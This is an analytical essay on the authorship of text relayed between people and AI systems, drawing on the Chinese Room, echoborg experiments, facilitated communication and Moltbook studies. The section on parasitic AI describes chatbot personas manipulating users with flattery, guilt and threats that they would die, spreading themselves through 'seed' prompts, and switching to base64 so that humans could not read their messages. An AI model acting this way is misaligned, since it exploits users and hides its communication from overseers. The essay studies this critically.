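Searle argues against the view he calls strong AI, which holds that a suitably programmed computer literally understands what it reads. The person in the room has everything a program could give a computer but understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

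The room is also an extreme case of a person passing on a machine's words. The occupant can't read the symbols and so can't reject a false answer, choose the wittier of two or correct a mistake in the story. The occupant's only power over the answer is to stop work, which leaves the question unanswered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes an earlier story, published by Anatoly Mickevich in 1961, in which many people share the work. In a stadium, 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours doing small calculations on binary numbers and handing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. No student could have improved the translation's wording, though any of them could have spoiled it with a wrong digit.

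According to the systems reply, the occupant doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of person, rules, notes and stored symbols does. The occupant is only a part of it, like a computer's processor. Searle answers that the occupant could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work mentally and leave the room. The occupant would then contain the entire system and still have no idea which symbol means "hamburger". Searle also finds it hard to believe that combining a person who doesn't understand Chinese with some bits of paper could produce something that does.

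Critics have replied that memorising the rules doesn't turn the person into the system. John Haugeland argued that the person merely implements the system, so we can't infer from the person's ignorance what the larger system understands. David Cole and Ned Block compared the case to multiple personality, with an English speaker and a Chinese speaker in one head who know nothing of each other. A related proposal, the virtual mind reply, is that a running program may create a new agent distinct from both the person and the machinery, as a game console creates characters. One system could then run two such agents at once, one speaking only Chinese and the other only English.

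Searle's rejoinder shows that a system can't gain understanding just because its parts are spread around a room. It is weaker against Cole and Block, because Searle asks the English speaker whether anyone in the room understands Chinese, and they think the English speaker is the wrong person to ask.

We can decide whether someone who relays words is their author without settling this dispute. Searle and the defenders of the systems reply agree that the occupant doesn't understand the Chinese, although a few critics dispute this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. If a system or a virtual mind understands the answers, it is a good candidate for their author. If nothing does, we might say that the answers have no author in Goffman's full sense, since nobody chose the sentiments in them. Either way, the occupant doesn't become the author by writing out the symbols, and an operator who pastes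 in a finished post has an even weaker claim to authorship.

### When the chatbot does the asking

In 2025, some chatbot users were in a position close to that of Searle's occupant. They were passing messages between two chatbots online when the chatbots switched to base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits that people can't read at sight. The users presumably no longer knew what they were passing on, but unlike Searle's occupant, they could have decoded every message in seconds with a free tool. They could also have refused to pass on any message, but they seem not to have done so.

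The exchange is one of many that Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, collected by looking through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. Lopez found almost nothing like it before January 2025 and a sudden increase from the start of April. Nearly every case was traceable to ChatGPT, and probably to its 4o model. Users would report having "awakened" a persona, a character the chatbot kept up over many conversations. In May they would introduce it on Reddit with a few lines of their own, followed by a long manifesto from the persona. Soon the model was writing most of the comments on these accounts, and by the summer some users had stopped writing or even signing anything themselves, so their accounts only relayed the model's words verbatim.

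The personas and their users wrote "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, and "spores", which are files that describe one persona in enough detail to recreate it in a new conversation or on another company's model. When Lopez tried a few seeds, about half of them worked. Many user-persona pairs started discussion boards or campaigned for AI rights. They also promoted what Lopez calls Spiralism, a loose, almost religious set of ideas about spirals, recursion and machine awareness. Messages between personas often opened and closed with elaborate strings of symbols. Lopez thinks these served partly to show the user which part of the reply to copy and paste.

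In these cases, the model's text gave a person an aim, and often a title such as "Flamebearer", and the person did the posting. This reverses the arrangement with an OpenClaw agent, where a person writes a file that gives the model a character and an aim, and the model posts. Lopez regards the persona as the actor and the underlying model as the medium it exists in. Lopez calls the persona a parasite where it harms the user, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs.

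The similarity of the posts is the best evidence that the personas were in charge, but it is better evidence about authorship than about direction. People with very different interests ended up posting about the same themes, and some were upset to find that strangers had published what they had taken for private insights. Lopez judges that most of them weren't the sort of people to take up such projects unprompted. If people who have never met post the same unusual ideas, the ideas probably came from the model. But those people may still have decided for themselves what to do with the ideas, as readers of a horoscope column do.

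Other details in Lopez's post suggest that the users did some of the directing. In the few transcripts Lopez could find, the user had often begun by pasting in a seed, and so had asked for this kind of persona before it made any requests. Some personas opposed Spiralism, apparently because their users did. Lopez also grants that many users wanted unusual behaviour from the model and wanted to show it off.

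One reader, commenting on the post, objected that the users may simply have believed what they read. In the reader's view, someone who thinks a sentient being is in trouble will naturally post strange texts on its behalf, which is misguided altruism rather than infestation. The reader compared Lopez's account to a description of Christians that explains how the Bible gets them to copy it but omits what they believe. Lopez accepted that the users mostly acted from ordinary motives such as altruism and curiosity, but added that the chatbots had also fed their sense of self-importance. Lopez also denied that good motives settle the matter, since a mind-altering fungus would still be a parasite even if the ant it infected felt happy and eager to share the feeling.

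Both can be right, because the reader explains why the users posted, while Lopez asks who gained and who lost by it. Neither question settles whether the posting was the users' own conduct. If the argument about Moltbook is right that an agent isn't a puppet merely because a person supplied its aims, the same holds for a person whose aims came from a chatbot. Whether the posting was the person's own conduct depends on how the chatbot supplied those aims. If a user declines to post the manifesto, the persona drops the subject, and the user later posts it, the user has made a fairly ordinary choice. If the persona instead tries flattery, then guilt, then a threat that it will die, and would have gone on until something worked, it comes much closer to being the source of the post by Deery and Nahmias's standard.

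Only the private conversations could show which of these happened, and Lopez saw few of them. Public posts are also a skewed sample, because a user who dismissed the persona would have had nothing to post.

Raymond Douglas, in *Persona Parasitology*, suggests that neither the persona nor the user is in charge. On this view, a pattern of information that can live in both models and people is reproducing, and the persona is only a symptom of it. A persona could sincerely want peace and friendship and still belong to a pattern that spreads by exploiting people. Similarly, a chain letter that promises luck to those who copy it will outlast one that doesn't, although the letter has no intentions and the people copying it may only mean to be kind. Douglas expected competition to produce distinct strains suited to different websites and kinds of user, and wrote that if the personas still looked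 uniform in late 2026, that would count against strong selection. The idea could explain why certain texts spread, but someone still chose to paste each copy of a manifesto on Reddit.

### Speaking someone else's words aloud

Psychologists studied human relays long before there were capable chatbots, by having people repeat words they heard through a hidden earpiece. In the late 1970s, Stanley Milgram called such a speaker a "cyranoid", after *Cyrano de Bergerac*, the play in which Cyrano tells Christian what to say to Roxane. In one trial, teachers interviewed children aged 11 and 12 while Milgram supplied the children's answers. *A truly human interface* (Corti and Gillespie, 2015) reports that all the teachers seemed to accept the interviews as genuine.

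Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie, of the London School of Economics, later repeated Milgram's trials more systematically. They report in *Revisiting Milgram's cyranoid method* that people who didn't know about the arrangement thought the cyranoid was speaking for themselves, even when a child voiced an adult's words or an adult a child's. One pair consisted of a 12-year-old boy and a professor, played by Gillespie. Slate (2014) reports that the illusion worked equally well when they swapped roles and the professor spoke the boy's words, though listeners thought he seemed a bit dim. They had noticed something wrong with the words but attributed it to the person speaking them.

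Gillespie and Corti (2016), in *The Body That Speaks*, place the method in a table that combines three kinds of body with two sources of speech:

| Body | Words from a person | Words from a program |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | Remote-controlled robot | Autonomous robot |
| Virtual | Avatar | Intelligent virtual agent |
| Human | Cyranoid | Echoborg |

An echoborg is a person whose words come wholly or partly from a computer program. A forum account has no body, but its label similarly tells readers what kind of speaker to expect. Someone who publishes a model's words under their own name is most like an echoborg, while someone who poses as an AI agent on Moltbook corresponds to the remote-controlled robot in a Wizard of Oz experiment.

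Gillespie and Corti note that speechwriters and teleprompters also separate the speaker from the source, but an echoborg, unlike a prepared speech, can adapt to a live conversation. A practised speaker can repeat words about a quarter of a second after hearing them, roughly the length of a syllable.

### Three experiments with an echoborg

Corti and Gillespie ran three experiments, each with ten-minute conversations. All three used the chatbot Cleverbot, and the last also used Mitsuku and Rose.

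Study 1 was a Turing test with 41 judges. Each judge typed messages to the chatbot Cleverbot and to a human volunteer, then said which was the human. For 21 judges, the replies appeared on a screen. For the other 20, two young women sat about six feet away and spoke the replies, one for the chatbot and the other for the volunteer. The judges knew that neither woman was using her own words. All 21 judges in the text group identified the human, as did 18 of the 20 in the spoken group, a difference small enough to be chance. But the human voice did make the chatbot seem more human, with its average rating rising from 2.14 in text to 4.05 in speech on a scale from 1 to 10. The volunteers' ratings didn't change significantly.

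In Study 2, Corti and Gillespie asked people directly whose words they were hearing. They told 58 participants that the other party would be either relaying a chatbot's words or imitating a chatbot in their own words. The words always came from the chatbot. Participants spoke aloud, and a researcher in the next room typed what they said into Cleverbot. Thirty read the replies on a screen. The other 28 sat facing a woman who spoke the replies, and they didn't know she was wearing an earpiece.

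The same program supplied the words in both groups. Of those who read the replies, 11 of 30 (37%) mistakenly thought that a person was imitating a chatbot. Of those who heard the woman say them face to face, 22 of 28 (79%) made this mistake, crediting the words to her. The odds of the mistake were 6.33 times higher in the second group.

Corti and Gillespie attribute the result to salience. When the evidence is unclear, people credit the most visible cause, and a human body is very visible. The hidden earpiece may also have contributed. A participant who could see no way for a chatbot's words to reach the woman had good reason to conclude that she was making them up, whereas people expect to find chatbots in chat windows. A third group that could see the earpiece would help separate the two explanations. If most of them still thought she was imitating, then seeing a human body would be enough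 to mislead people.

In Study 3, the researchers told the 41 participants that they would be chatting with another participant, so they had no reason to think about chatbots. Afterwards, 14 of the 21 who had read the replies on a screen said they felt they had been talking to a computer, compared with only 3 of the 20 who had met a woman face to face. But 15 of those 20 suspected that she was acting or following a script, and some guessed that the study was about shyness or autism. The face-to-face group rated her no more human-like than the text group rated its chat partner, and felt less comfortable. They attributed her odd remarks to her character or her instructions, much as Slate's listeners had decided that the professor was dim.

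These were small experiments with young women as the speakers, and people in a psychology laboratory may be unusually quick to suspect acting. The relay wasn't purely verbatim either. In the last two studies, the researcher sometimes shortened what participants said before typing it in. Corti and Gillespie also replaced some of Cleverbot's answers with fixed ones, such as identifying itself as Kim, a psychology student from London, whenever someone asked its name.

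Cleverbot generates its replies by drawing on earlier online conversations with people, so a stranger may have originally typed some of its lines. A participant who believed a person had written the words could therefore have been partly right, but mistaken about who that person was.

### Turing tests with current models

Judges in 2015 could spot Cleverbot from its words alone, but judges today do much worse with current models. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges exchange messages with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then asked which was the person. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, far more often than they chose the real person. They chose another model, LLaMa-3.1-405B, 56% of the time and the 1960s program ELIZA 23%. Jones and Bergen then gave 205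 new participants fifteen minutes. Even with the extra time, judges took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of the games and LLaMa in 56%.

Jones and Bergen instructed the two successful models in the five-minute tests to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Without that character, GPT-4.5's success rate fell to 36% and LLaMa's to 38%. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen's view that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. Part of the models' success therefore came from a person, just as an operator's SOUL.md file contributes to an agent's posts.

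A later experiment removed most of that help. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that human players received and had it write its own instructions. They added only a rule that each answer should be about as long as the human's. The game was in Finnish, which they expected to be harder for the model because it was trained on less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Games had no time limit and lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided.

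With so few games, the result can't rule out that Finnish judges have some skill, and is compatible with their being right about two times in three. But it suggests that a current model can devise a convincing character for itself.

After each answer, the judges recorded a guess and their reason for it, and Segersven and Henttonen sorted 178 of these guesses by method. Judges who went by language did worse than chance. They tended to take colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, and one cited a missing comma and a word form like "gonna". Judges who tested for the known abilities and limits of language models were right more often than wrong, although only 24 guesses used this method. Someone who concludes that an operator wrote a relayed post because it is chatty and has a typo is using the same method as the judges who did worse than chance.

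Machines are still easier to detect in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a spoken version of the test, listeners judged 37.8% of the best system's English responses to be human, compared with 86.7% of real speakers' responses. In Chinese the figures were 36.6% and 70%. If a person read a current model's replies aloud, listeners would hear a real human voice and lose that clue as well.

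## Whether the people involved know who wrote it

An obvious way to find out who wrote a post is to ask the person who runs the account. The operator was there when it was made, while audiences see only the result and often misjudge where words come from, as the echoborg experiments showed. But the operator may lie, and even an honest answer may be wrong, since psychologists have found that people sometimes claim what someone else did or credit others with what they did themselves.

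### The feeling of having done something

In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley argued that we infer, rather than directly perceive, that our thoughts cause our actions, much as we infer that one billiard ball has set another moving. We make this inference when the thought comes just before the act (priority), the thought fits the act (consistency), and no other cause is apparent (exclusivity). Suppose you are looking at a tree on a windless day and think that a certain branch is about to move, and it does. If this happens repeatedly, you will probably begin to feel that you are moving the branch. You won't feel this if the branch moves before you think of it, if something else moves instead, or if you notice a lumberjack who could be moving it.

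According to Wegner and Wheatley, we are in the same position with our own arms and legs. Unconscious processes in the brain may produce both the thought and the movement, and we then assume the thought caused the movement. The feeling of having caused it is often right, but it doesn't prove that we did. Wegner later called this feeling "an indication that we think we have caused an action".

Wegner and Wheatley tested the timing condition by having 51 students each share a computer mouse with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. Both rested their fingers on a small board fixed to the mouse and slowly moved a cursor around a picture of about fifty toys from the children's book *I Spy*. About every 30 seconds, the student heard music through headphones, the signal to stop the cursor. The student then rated the stop on a scale from "I allowed the stop to happen" (0%) to "I intended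 to make the stop" (100%). On each trial the student also heard a word, such as "swan", and believed that the partner was hearing different words.

The partner was actually hearing instructions. On four trials, the partner was told to force the cursor to stop on a particular toy. When students heard that toy's name 30 seconds before the stop or 1 second after it, they rated their intention at roughly 45%, and when they heard it 5 seconds or 1 second before, at roughly 60%. On trials where the partner let them stop wherever they liked, the average was 56%. Hearing the toy's name just before a forced stop therefore made the stop feel about as intentional as a free one. The words don't seem to have influenced where the students moved the cursor, because on the free trials they stopped hardly any closer to a toy when they had just heard its name (7.6 cm away on average) than when they had heard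 some other word (7.8 cm).

The data were incomplete because the partner couldn't always force the stop. Each timing had usable ratings from only 27 to 40 students, and only eight students had ratings for all four timings. Nahmias (2005), in *Agency, authorship, and illusion*, objects that a rise from 45% to 60% doesn't show that students felt they had made the stop. A rating near the middle is also a sensible answer from someone who is moving a board with another person. The students may have known that they were moving it jointly, and the word may have slightly raised their estimate of their own share.

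Nahmias also doubts that Wegner's three conditions are sufficient or necessary for the feeling. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a patient, Christina, who lost the sense of where her body was and learned to move by watching her limbs. Her intentions came before her movements, matched them and were their only apparent cause, yet she felt disembodied. A practised musician, meanwhile, can feel fully responsible for a passage without thinking of each note beforehand. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, a review of this research, contrasts Wegner's view with one that traces the feeling mainly to the motor system, which predicts how a movement will feel. If the movement feels as predicted, we experience it as ours. Nahmias accepts that Wegner's conditions contribute to the feeling, which is enough to explain how it might mislead an operator.

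### Prompting a model

Bodily feedback can do little to help people judge whether they wrote a text that a model produced. Operators feel themselves type the prompt, but they feel nothing comparable when the model replies. Nahmias notes that mental acts such as calculating and planning also lack this feedback, so Wegner's conditions are more likely to be enough for them. The same may be true of writing with a model.

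On Wegner's account, the operator of a hand relay could easily feel like the author of a whole post after supplying only its point. Suppose the operator thinks that untested backups are worthless and asks a chatbot for a post saying so, which appears a few seconds later. The thought came just before the text, and the text fits it. The operator had no particular wording in mind, so the chatbot's wording can't clash with what the operator meant to write. The chatbot is a visible rival cause of the text, but an operator who regards it as a tool, like a spell checker, may not count it as one.

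Wishing for a good result may strengthen the feeling of having influenced it. In *Everyday Magical Powers*, by Pronin, Wegner and colleagues, people watched someone shoot a basketball. Those who had positive thoughts about his shots beforehand were more likely to feel that they had influenced his success. An operator who hopes for a witty post and gets one is in a similar position, except that the prompt did have some influence.

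With an agent loop, the feeling of authorship should err the other way. The operator who used fifty sample threads to perfect an agent's insults against a rival might be asleep a month later when the agent posts one. Because the operator wasn't thinking of the insult just beforehand and the agent is an obvious alternative cause, the insult may feel like the agent's doing, although the operator arranged it. But the operator can remember the fifty tests and could report them truthfully. A sincere report of what someone did, such as what they typed or whether they read the post before it went out, is much better evidence than a report of how much the result feels like their own.

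Operators could check themselves by writing down the point they expect, and any phrases they have in mind, before they read the model's reply. Otherwise they can easily read a good sentence and believe they had been about to say it.

### Facilitated communication

The best-studied case of people failing to recognise their own words is facilitated communication, in which a helper supports the hand or arm of someone who can't speak, often because of autism or cerebral palsy, while that person picks out letters on a keyboard. The teacher Rosemary Crossley developed the method in Australia in the 1970s and 1980s. Helpers were supposed to steady the hand and draw it back after each letter, without influencing the choice of letters. People who had never spoken a word then seemed to write sentences and even long reports.

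In facilitated communication, much depended on whether the messages came from the disabled people they were attributed to. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* (Faure, Legou and Gepner, 2021) mentions a girl with cerebral palsy who typed that she wanted to leave her institution and go to school, and a court allowed her to do so. In the United States, typed messages contained accusations of sexual abuse.

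Investigators can use a message-passing test to find out who is writing. They show the typist one picture and the helper either the same picture or a different one, and neither can see the other's. Suppose the typist sees a key and the helper sees a cup. If the typed word is "key", it came from the typist, and if it is "cup", it came from the helper. When both see a key, a correct answer doesn't show who wrote it, since either could have supplied it.

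Faure and colleagues describe an abuse case involving facilitated communication in which the answers were all correct when the helper had the same information as the typist, and nearly all wrong when the helper had different information. *Clever Hands* (Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, 2003) summarises the controlled studies. When researchers played separate questions to the typist and helper through headphones, the typed answers matched the helpers' questions. Other researchers gave typists a message or showed them an object while the helper was away, and the typists couldn't describe it when the helper returned. A few controlled studies found typists passing on information of their own, but the great majority indicated that the helpers were producing the words. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association now discourages therapists from teaching the method.

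Hundreds of helpers have said that the words came from the typist, and Wegner and colleagues think it unlikely that so many people were lying. They ran five experiments to find out how someone could write a message without realizing it. In the first, 64 students tried to answer yes-or-no questions at random. They were right on 82% of easy questions, such as whether a triangle has three sides, and 54% of hard ones. In the second, the chance to win $50 for answering most randomly made no difference, so people seem to find it hard to avoid giving an answer they know.

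In the third experiment, 19 students took the helper's position. Each rested two fingers on a "yes" key and a "no" key, with a partner's fingers on top, and tried to sense which key the partner wanted to press. The partner heard no questions, so couldn't have answered any. The students still got 87% of the easy questions right, and on average they credited the partner with 36% of the influence on the answers. None gave the correct figure, which was zero.

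The students' beliefs about the method affected whom they credited. In the fourth experiment, those who had watched a film promoting facilitated communication credited the partner with 41% of the influence, compared with 24% among those who had watched a film debunking it. The believers were also more likely to report a pulse in the partner's finger just before they responded. But the film didn't affect how many questions they got right. In the fifth experiment, some students didn't touch the partner at all and only tried to empathise. They did just as well on the easy questions and still credited the partner with 32% of the influence.

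These results fit Wegner's third condition, since the partner was another visible possible cause. However, most of the 19 students in the third experiment gave themselves the larger share, and they were only pressing one of two keys. Real helpers have denied any part in whole conversations. The experiments show how such a mistake can begin, but they don't reproduce one as extreme.

### The defenders' evidence

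Heyworth, Chan and Lawson (2022), in *Perspective*, argue that researchers should reconsider the method. They count about 40 quantitative studies against it, mostly from the 1990s, and over 100 peer-reviewed articles in its favour. The totals aren't comparable, because many of the favourable articles analyse texts or videos from ordinary sessions, where nobody controlled what the helper knew. Heyworth and colleagues also point to people who began with a helper and later learned to type alone. What these people type now is clearly their own, but that doesn't establish who wrote their earlier messages.

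Their main complaint is that message-passing tests are unfair to autistic people, who may be anxious in an unfamiliar room with an unfamiliar task. Jaswal, Wayne and Golino (2020), in *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication*, add that speaking children get years of practice in telling adults things the adults don't know, while nonspeaking children don't. Anxiety and lack of practice could well explain why a typist who has seen a key fails to type "key", but not why the typed word is "cup".

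Jaswal and colleagues instead fitted eye-tracking glasses to nine nonspeaking autistic adults who spelled by pointing to letters on a board. An assistant held the board in front of the participants but did not touch them. The participants answered 24 questions about a text that the assistant had read aloud. They pointed to about one letter a second, and 94% of the letters were correct for the words they spelled. On average they looked at 71% of the correct letters before pointing to them, typically about half a second ahead. Like people who type fluently, they were slower at the start of a new word and faster on common pairs of letters.

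Jaswal and colleagues argue that cues from the assistant couldn't produce this performance. The assistant would have to signal one of 26 letters, and the participant would have to notice the signal, interpret it and act on it, about once a second. This is a serious problem for the idea that the assistant cues every letter separately, but less so if the participants knew some spelling, because someone who has pointed to S, U, N, F and L hardly needs a cue for the O. An assistant who spells fluently might also give cues more slowly at the start of a word. The participants looked at letters before pointing to them, which shows that they were aiming but not what made them choose those letters.

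A helper could give cues without touching the participant. *How Effectively does the Ideomotor Response Explain Cueing in Facilitated Communication?*, an article on a website critical of the method, quotes an earlier researcher, Kezuka, who saw helpers' heads waver and their eyes stop near the correct answer. Six of the nine participants in the study by Jaswal and colleagues never looked at the assistant while spelling, so facial cues can't explain their results, but slight movements of the board still might. The researchers chose not to use a message-passing test. The assistant knew the text, and open questions, such as what the participant had to wait for, had no correct answer to check against.

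Faure and colleagues measured movement instead, using sensors on the index fingers of a deaf autistic boy of 17 and of the teacher who helped him type. When the teacher held his hand, his finger began to move first in 83% of cases. With support at the elbow, his finger moved first in 55% of cases, and in another 43% the sensor detected no movement of the teacher's finger. The researchers conclude that he was at least a co-author of the messages. But they studied one person and analysed only 57 to 80 seconds of typing for each kind of support, from passages they had selected as typical. They also acknowledge that, with forearm support, small muscle movements could have guided him without the sensors detecting them. Even if he started every movement himself, that wouldn't show who composed the messages, since a person relaying a model's output by hand also makes every movement while typing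 the model's words.

The boy typed quickly and without errors on his own, but only single words from a set of about fifty. He produced sentences only when the teacher was supporting him. The teacher may have helped him express more than he could alone, or may have supplied the sentences, and a sensor on a finger can't show which.

A third group looked for the typists' own styles. Nicoli, Pavon and colleagues (2023), in *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text*, collected more than half a million words that 17 Italians had typed with helpers. They first compared typists who shared a helper. Using only how often each text contained the thousand most common words, a program always matched the two halves of one typist's work. If the helper had written everything in one style, the program should have matched the halves only by chance.

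Nicoli and colleagues then looked at ten typists who between them had seven helpers. The typists' texts grouped mainly by helper, but the typist also affected the style. Texts by one typist with different helpers were 0.89 apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 2, while texts that shared neither typist nor helper were 1.10 apart. Texts that shared a helper but came from typists with dissimilar styles were also 0.89 apart, so by this measure the typist and the helper affected the style about equally.

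Nicoli and colleagues credit Saloviita with the objection that a helper may write differently with different people. A novelist can give each character a distinct voice, and several helpers might settle on a similar voice for the same typist if they all know that person or have read the earlier texts. Nicoli and colleagues agree that stylistic analysis can't show whose thoughts a text expresses.

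Together, the later studies give some reason to think that typists take an active part in the movement and perhaps influence the wording. They are much weaker evidence that typists decide what the messages say. A typist who reliably passed on facts that the helper didn't know would provide stronger evidence of that, regardless of how the typist's eyes or fingers moved.

### What a text depends on

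The message-passing test succeeds where sincere reports fail because it shows whose information the text depends on. In this counterfactual test, investigators change only what one person knows and check whether the text changes too. If the typist's picture changes from a key to a shoe and the typed word is still "cup", the typist's knowledge isn't affecting the text, however strongly the helper feels that the typist is writing.

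A text can depend on information from someone who didn't write it. A newspaper report of a fire depends on what a witness saw, but the reporter wrote it. The content and the wording may therefore have different sources, so each needs its own test. In the backup example, the topic depends on the operator's request and most of the wording depends on the model, even if the operator feels responsible for both.

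### Signing a postcard

People who know that a machine wrote something may still put their own name on it. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, ran two experiments with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. In July 2022 they had 30 people each produce four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. Each participant wrote one postcard themselves, edited up to 30 words of an AI draft for another, chose one of three AI drafts for the third, and received a finished text for the last. They then uploaded each postcard to a website and filled in a blank field for the author.

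The participants also rated who each text should belong to, on a scale from themselves to the AI. They placed all three kinds of AI-written postcard much closer to the AI than the postcard they had written themselves, with no clear differences among the three. Yet for each kind, only six or seven of the 30 participants named the AI as an author. Draxler and colleagues call this gap the AI Ghostwriter Effect. Half the participants had a model trained on samples of their own writing, while the others only believed they did, and the researchers detected no difference between the two groups.

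Participants felt more in control when they could edit a postcard than when they chose one of three. Choosing felt no different from receiving a finished text. That seems a fair judgement, since someone who picks one of three drafts contributes at most 1.6 bits of information.

In December 2022 Draxler and colleagues gave 96 other people two finished postcards each. They said that an AI had written one and a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written the other, although GPT-3 had written both. This time the participants picked the author from a menu that included the AI. For the postcard credited to the AI, 71 named the AI, and for the one credited to Sasha, 79 named a human ghostwriter. Participants also felt less ownership of the text credited to Sasha than of the text credited to the AI.

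People rarely credited the AI when they faced a blank field, but most did when it was listed as an option. The list probably accounts for much of the difference, although other things had changed too, including the release of ChatGPT at the end of November. In the second experiment, how strongly people felt that a text belonged to the AI correlated only weakly (0.24) with whether they credited it, so a byline is a poor guide even to what the person who chose it believes.

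Leaving the AI out of the author field need not be dishonest. Several participants called the AI a tool, and one compared a human ghostwriter to a personal assistant, who wouldn't necessarily sign a letter written for an employer. These people may have used the author field to name what Goffman calls the principal, here the person who sends the postcard and stands behind it. An operator who says "I wrote that" may likewise mean that they stand behind the text, without claiming to have produced the sentences.

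The experiments are weaker evidence about people who write their own prompts. Draxler and colleagues prepared the AI's texts in advance, and in the first experiment the website waited three seconds before showing them, to give the impression that the model was writing. Because the participants had no say in what the AI was asked to write, they had little chance to form the kind of prior thought that, on Wegner's account, makes a result feel like one's own. Someone who has spent an hour refining a prompt might claim the text with much more conviction.

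## What evidence can tell the arrangements apart

An agent loop, a posting script and a hand relay can all publish the sentence about backups word for word, so reading it more closely won't show which of them did. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of identity claims on Moltbook, the busiest account published 6,384 posts in 15 days, which suggests automation. But the researchers didn't check that the accounts were non-human, so they apply their findings only to text that looks like an agent's, whoever produced it.

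Some texts contain clues, such as the leftover drafts that Exame found in Moltbook comments. But most of the useful evidence comes from outside the text, from when a post appeared, what it responded to and any records of how it was made.

### The Moltbook timing study

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human from machine activity in 226,938 posts from the forum's first fourteen days by measuring how evenly each account spaced its posts. OpenClaw agents visit the forum on a timer, at first every four hours or more, so Li reasoned that an agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals, and that uneven gaps are a sign of a person, because people prompt their agents whenever they feel like it.

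Li measured unevenness with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. If an account's five posts are 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours apart, the mean gap is 4.0 hours and the standard deviation about 0.07, so the coefficient is about 0.02. If the gaps are 0.1, 0.3, 1.6 and 18 hours, the mean is 5.0 hours and the standard deviation about 7.5, so the coefficient is about 1.5.

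Li classed accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as ambiguous. Only 9,838 accounts had the five posts needed for a score. Li classed 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as ambiguous.

Li then looked for the origin of six themes that had made the news: AI consciousness, the crustacean religion, hostility to humans, cryptocurrency promotion, a secret language, and agents' talk of "my human". For each, Li found the earliest post or comment with certain keywords and looked up its author's score. Li counted a theme as probably human-seeded if that author scored above 1.0, or if the theme became less than half as common after an outage in early February. Consciousness, the religion and cryptocurrency met the first condition. Hostility met the second: its first post came from an account that scored 0.88,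 but hostile posts fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06%. Li attributed "my human" to Moltbook's instruction file, which uses the phrase, and left the secret language undecided. None of the six themes began with an account known to score below 0.5.

That result is weaker than it seems, because Li had scores for only four of the six first authors. Since 15.3% of scored accounts were below 0.5, four accounts picked at random would all score at least 0.5 about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). The declines are also hard to interpret, because use of "my human" fell almost fourfold, more than the religion or cryptocurrency themes did, and Li doesn't attribute that drop to people. The first account to use a word like "awareness" or "crypto" may not be the one that made the theme popular. The name on an early post may also be wrong, because Moltbook's database was still open to strangers at the time.

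The owner of the agent that founded the religion said it happened "while I slept", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* (2026). Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, doubts this but has no conclusive evidence against it. Li's timing score would provide such evidence only if irregular timing indicates a person.

Li did not know the arrangement behind any account and so could not check the scores directly. Promotional language and the characteristics of owners' X accounts showed no association with timing, so Li's main support for the method is the outage. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours by Li's count and reset every access key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that accounts with people behind them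 came back first.

Elsewhere, Li reports that the agents running on timers came back before the human operators, and treats that as support too. This is a weak test, because either order of return would count as confirmation. The overall figure of 36.9% also doesn't match the 54.8% reported for the whole sample. The dates Li gives in the methods put the outage at almost 68 hours, not 44, and the data include 101 comments from February 2, when the site was supposedly offline.

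Li also notes that about 82% of accounts posted too little to score, and that an operator could imitate a timer by scheduling prompts. Li did the study in under three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools and warned that errors may remain.

### What uneven gaps can mean

The posting script that publishes a line at two each day has gaps of exactly 24 hours. It therefore scores 0, the most autonomous score possible, although a person wrote every word. In a hand relay, an operator who pastes in a remark after work each day, within half an hour of the same time, scores about 0.02, the same as the regular agent in the first example.

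An agent loop can score high without human intervention. One reason is that an agent can visit the forum and decide not to post. Suppose it visits every four hours and posts on each visit independently with probability *p*. The number of visits from one post to the next has a mean of 1/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*, so the coefficient of variation is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on one visit in four scores about 0.87, which Li would class as ambiguous. To score below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three visits in four.

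Moltbook also shortened the interval between visits partway through the two weeks Li studied. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, compared archived copies of the forum's instruction files and found that the interval fell from four hours to 30 minutes on February 5. An agent that posted on every visit, for five days under each interval, would have 30 gaps of four hours and 240 of half an hour, and would score about 1.24.

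Some runs don't start from the timer. An agent may respond when another account mentions it, so the uneven gaps in the second example could easily come from an agent that several others mentioned on one afternoon. Li left comments out of the calculation to reduce this problem, but a mention can also lead an agent to write a new post. In *Autoreflection*, the philosopher Holly Lewis (2026) points out more mundane causes: a laptop may shut down, the owner may run out of paid usage, or the software may have to retry after hitting a limit.

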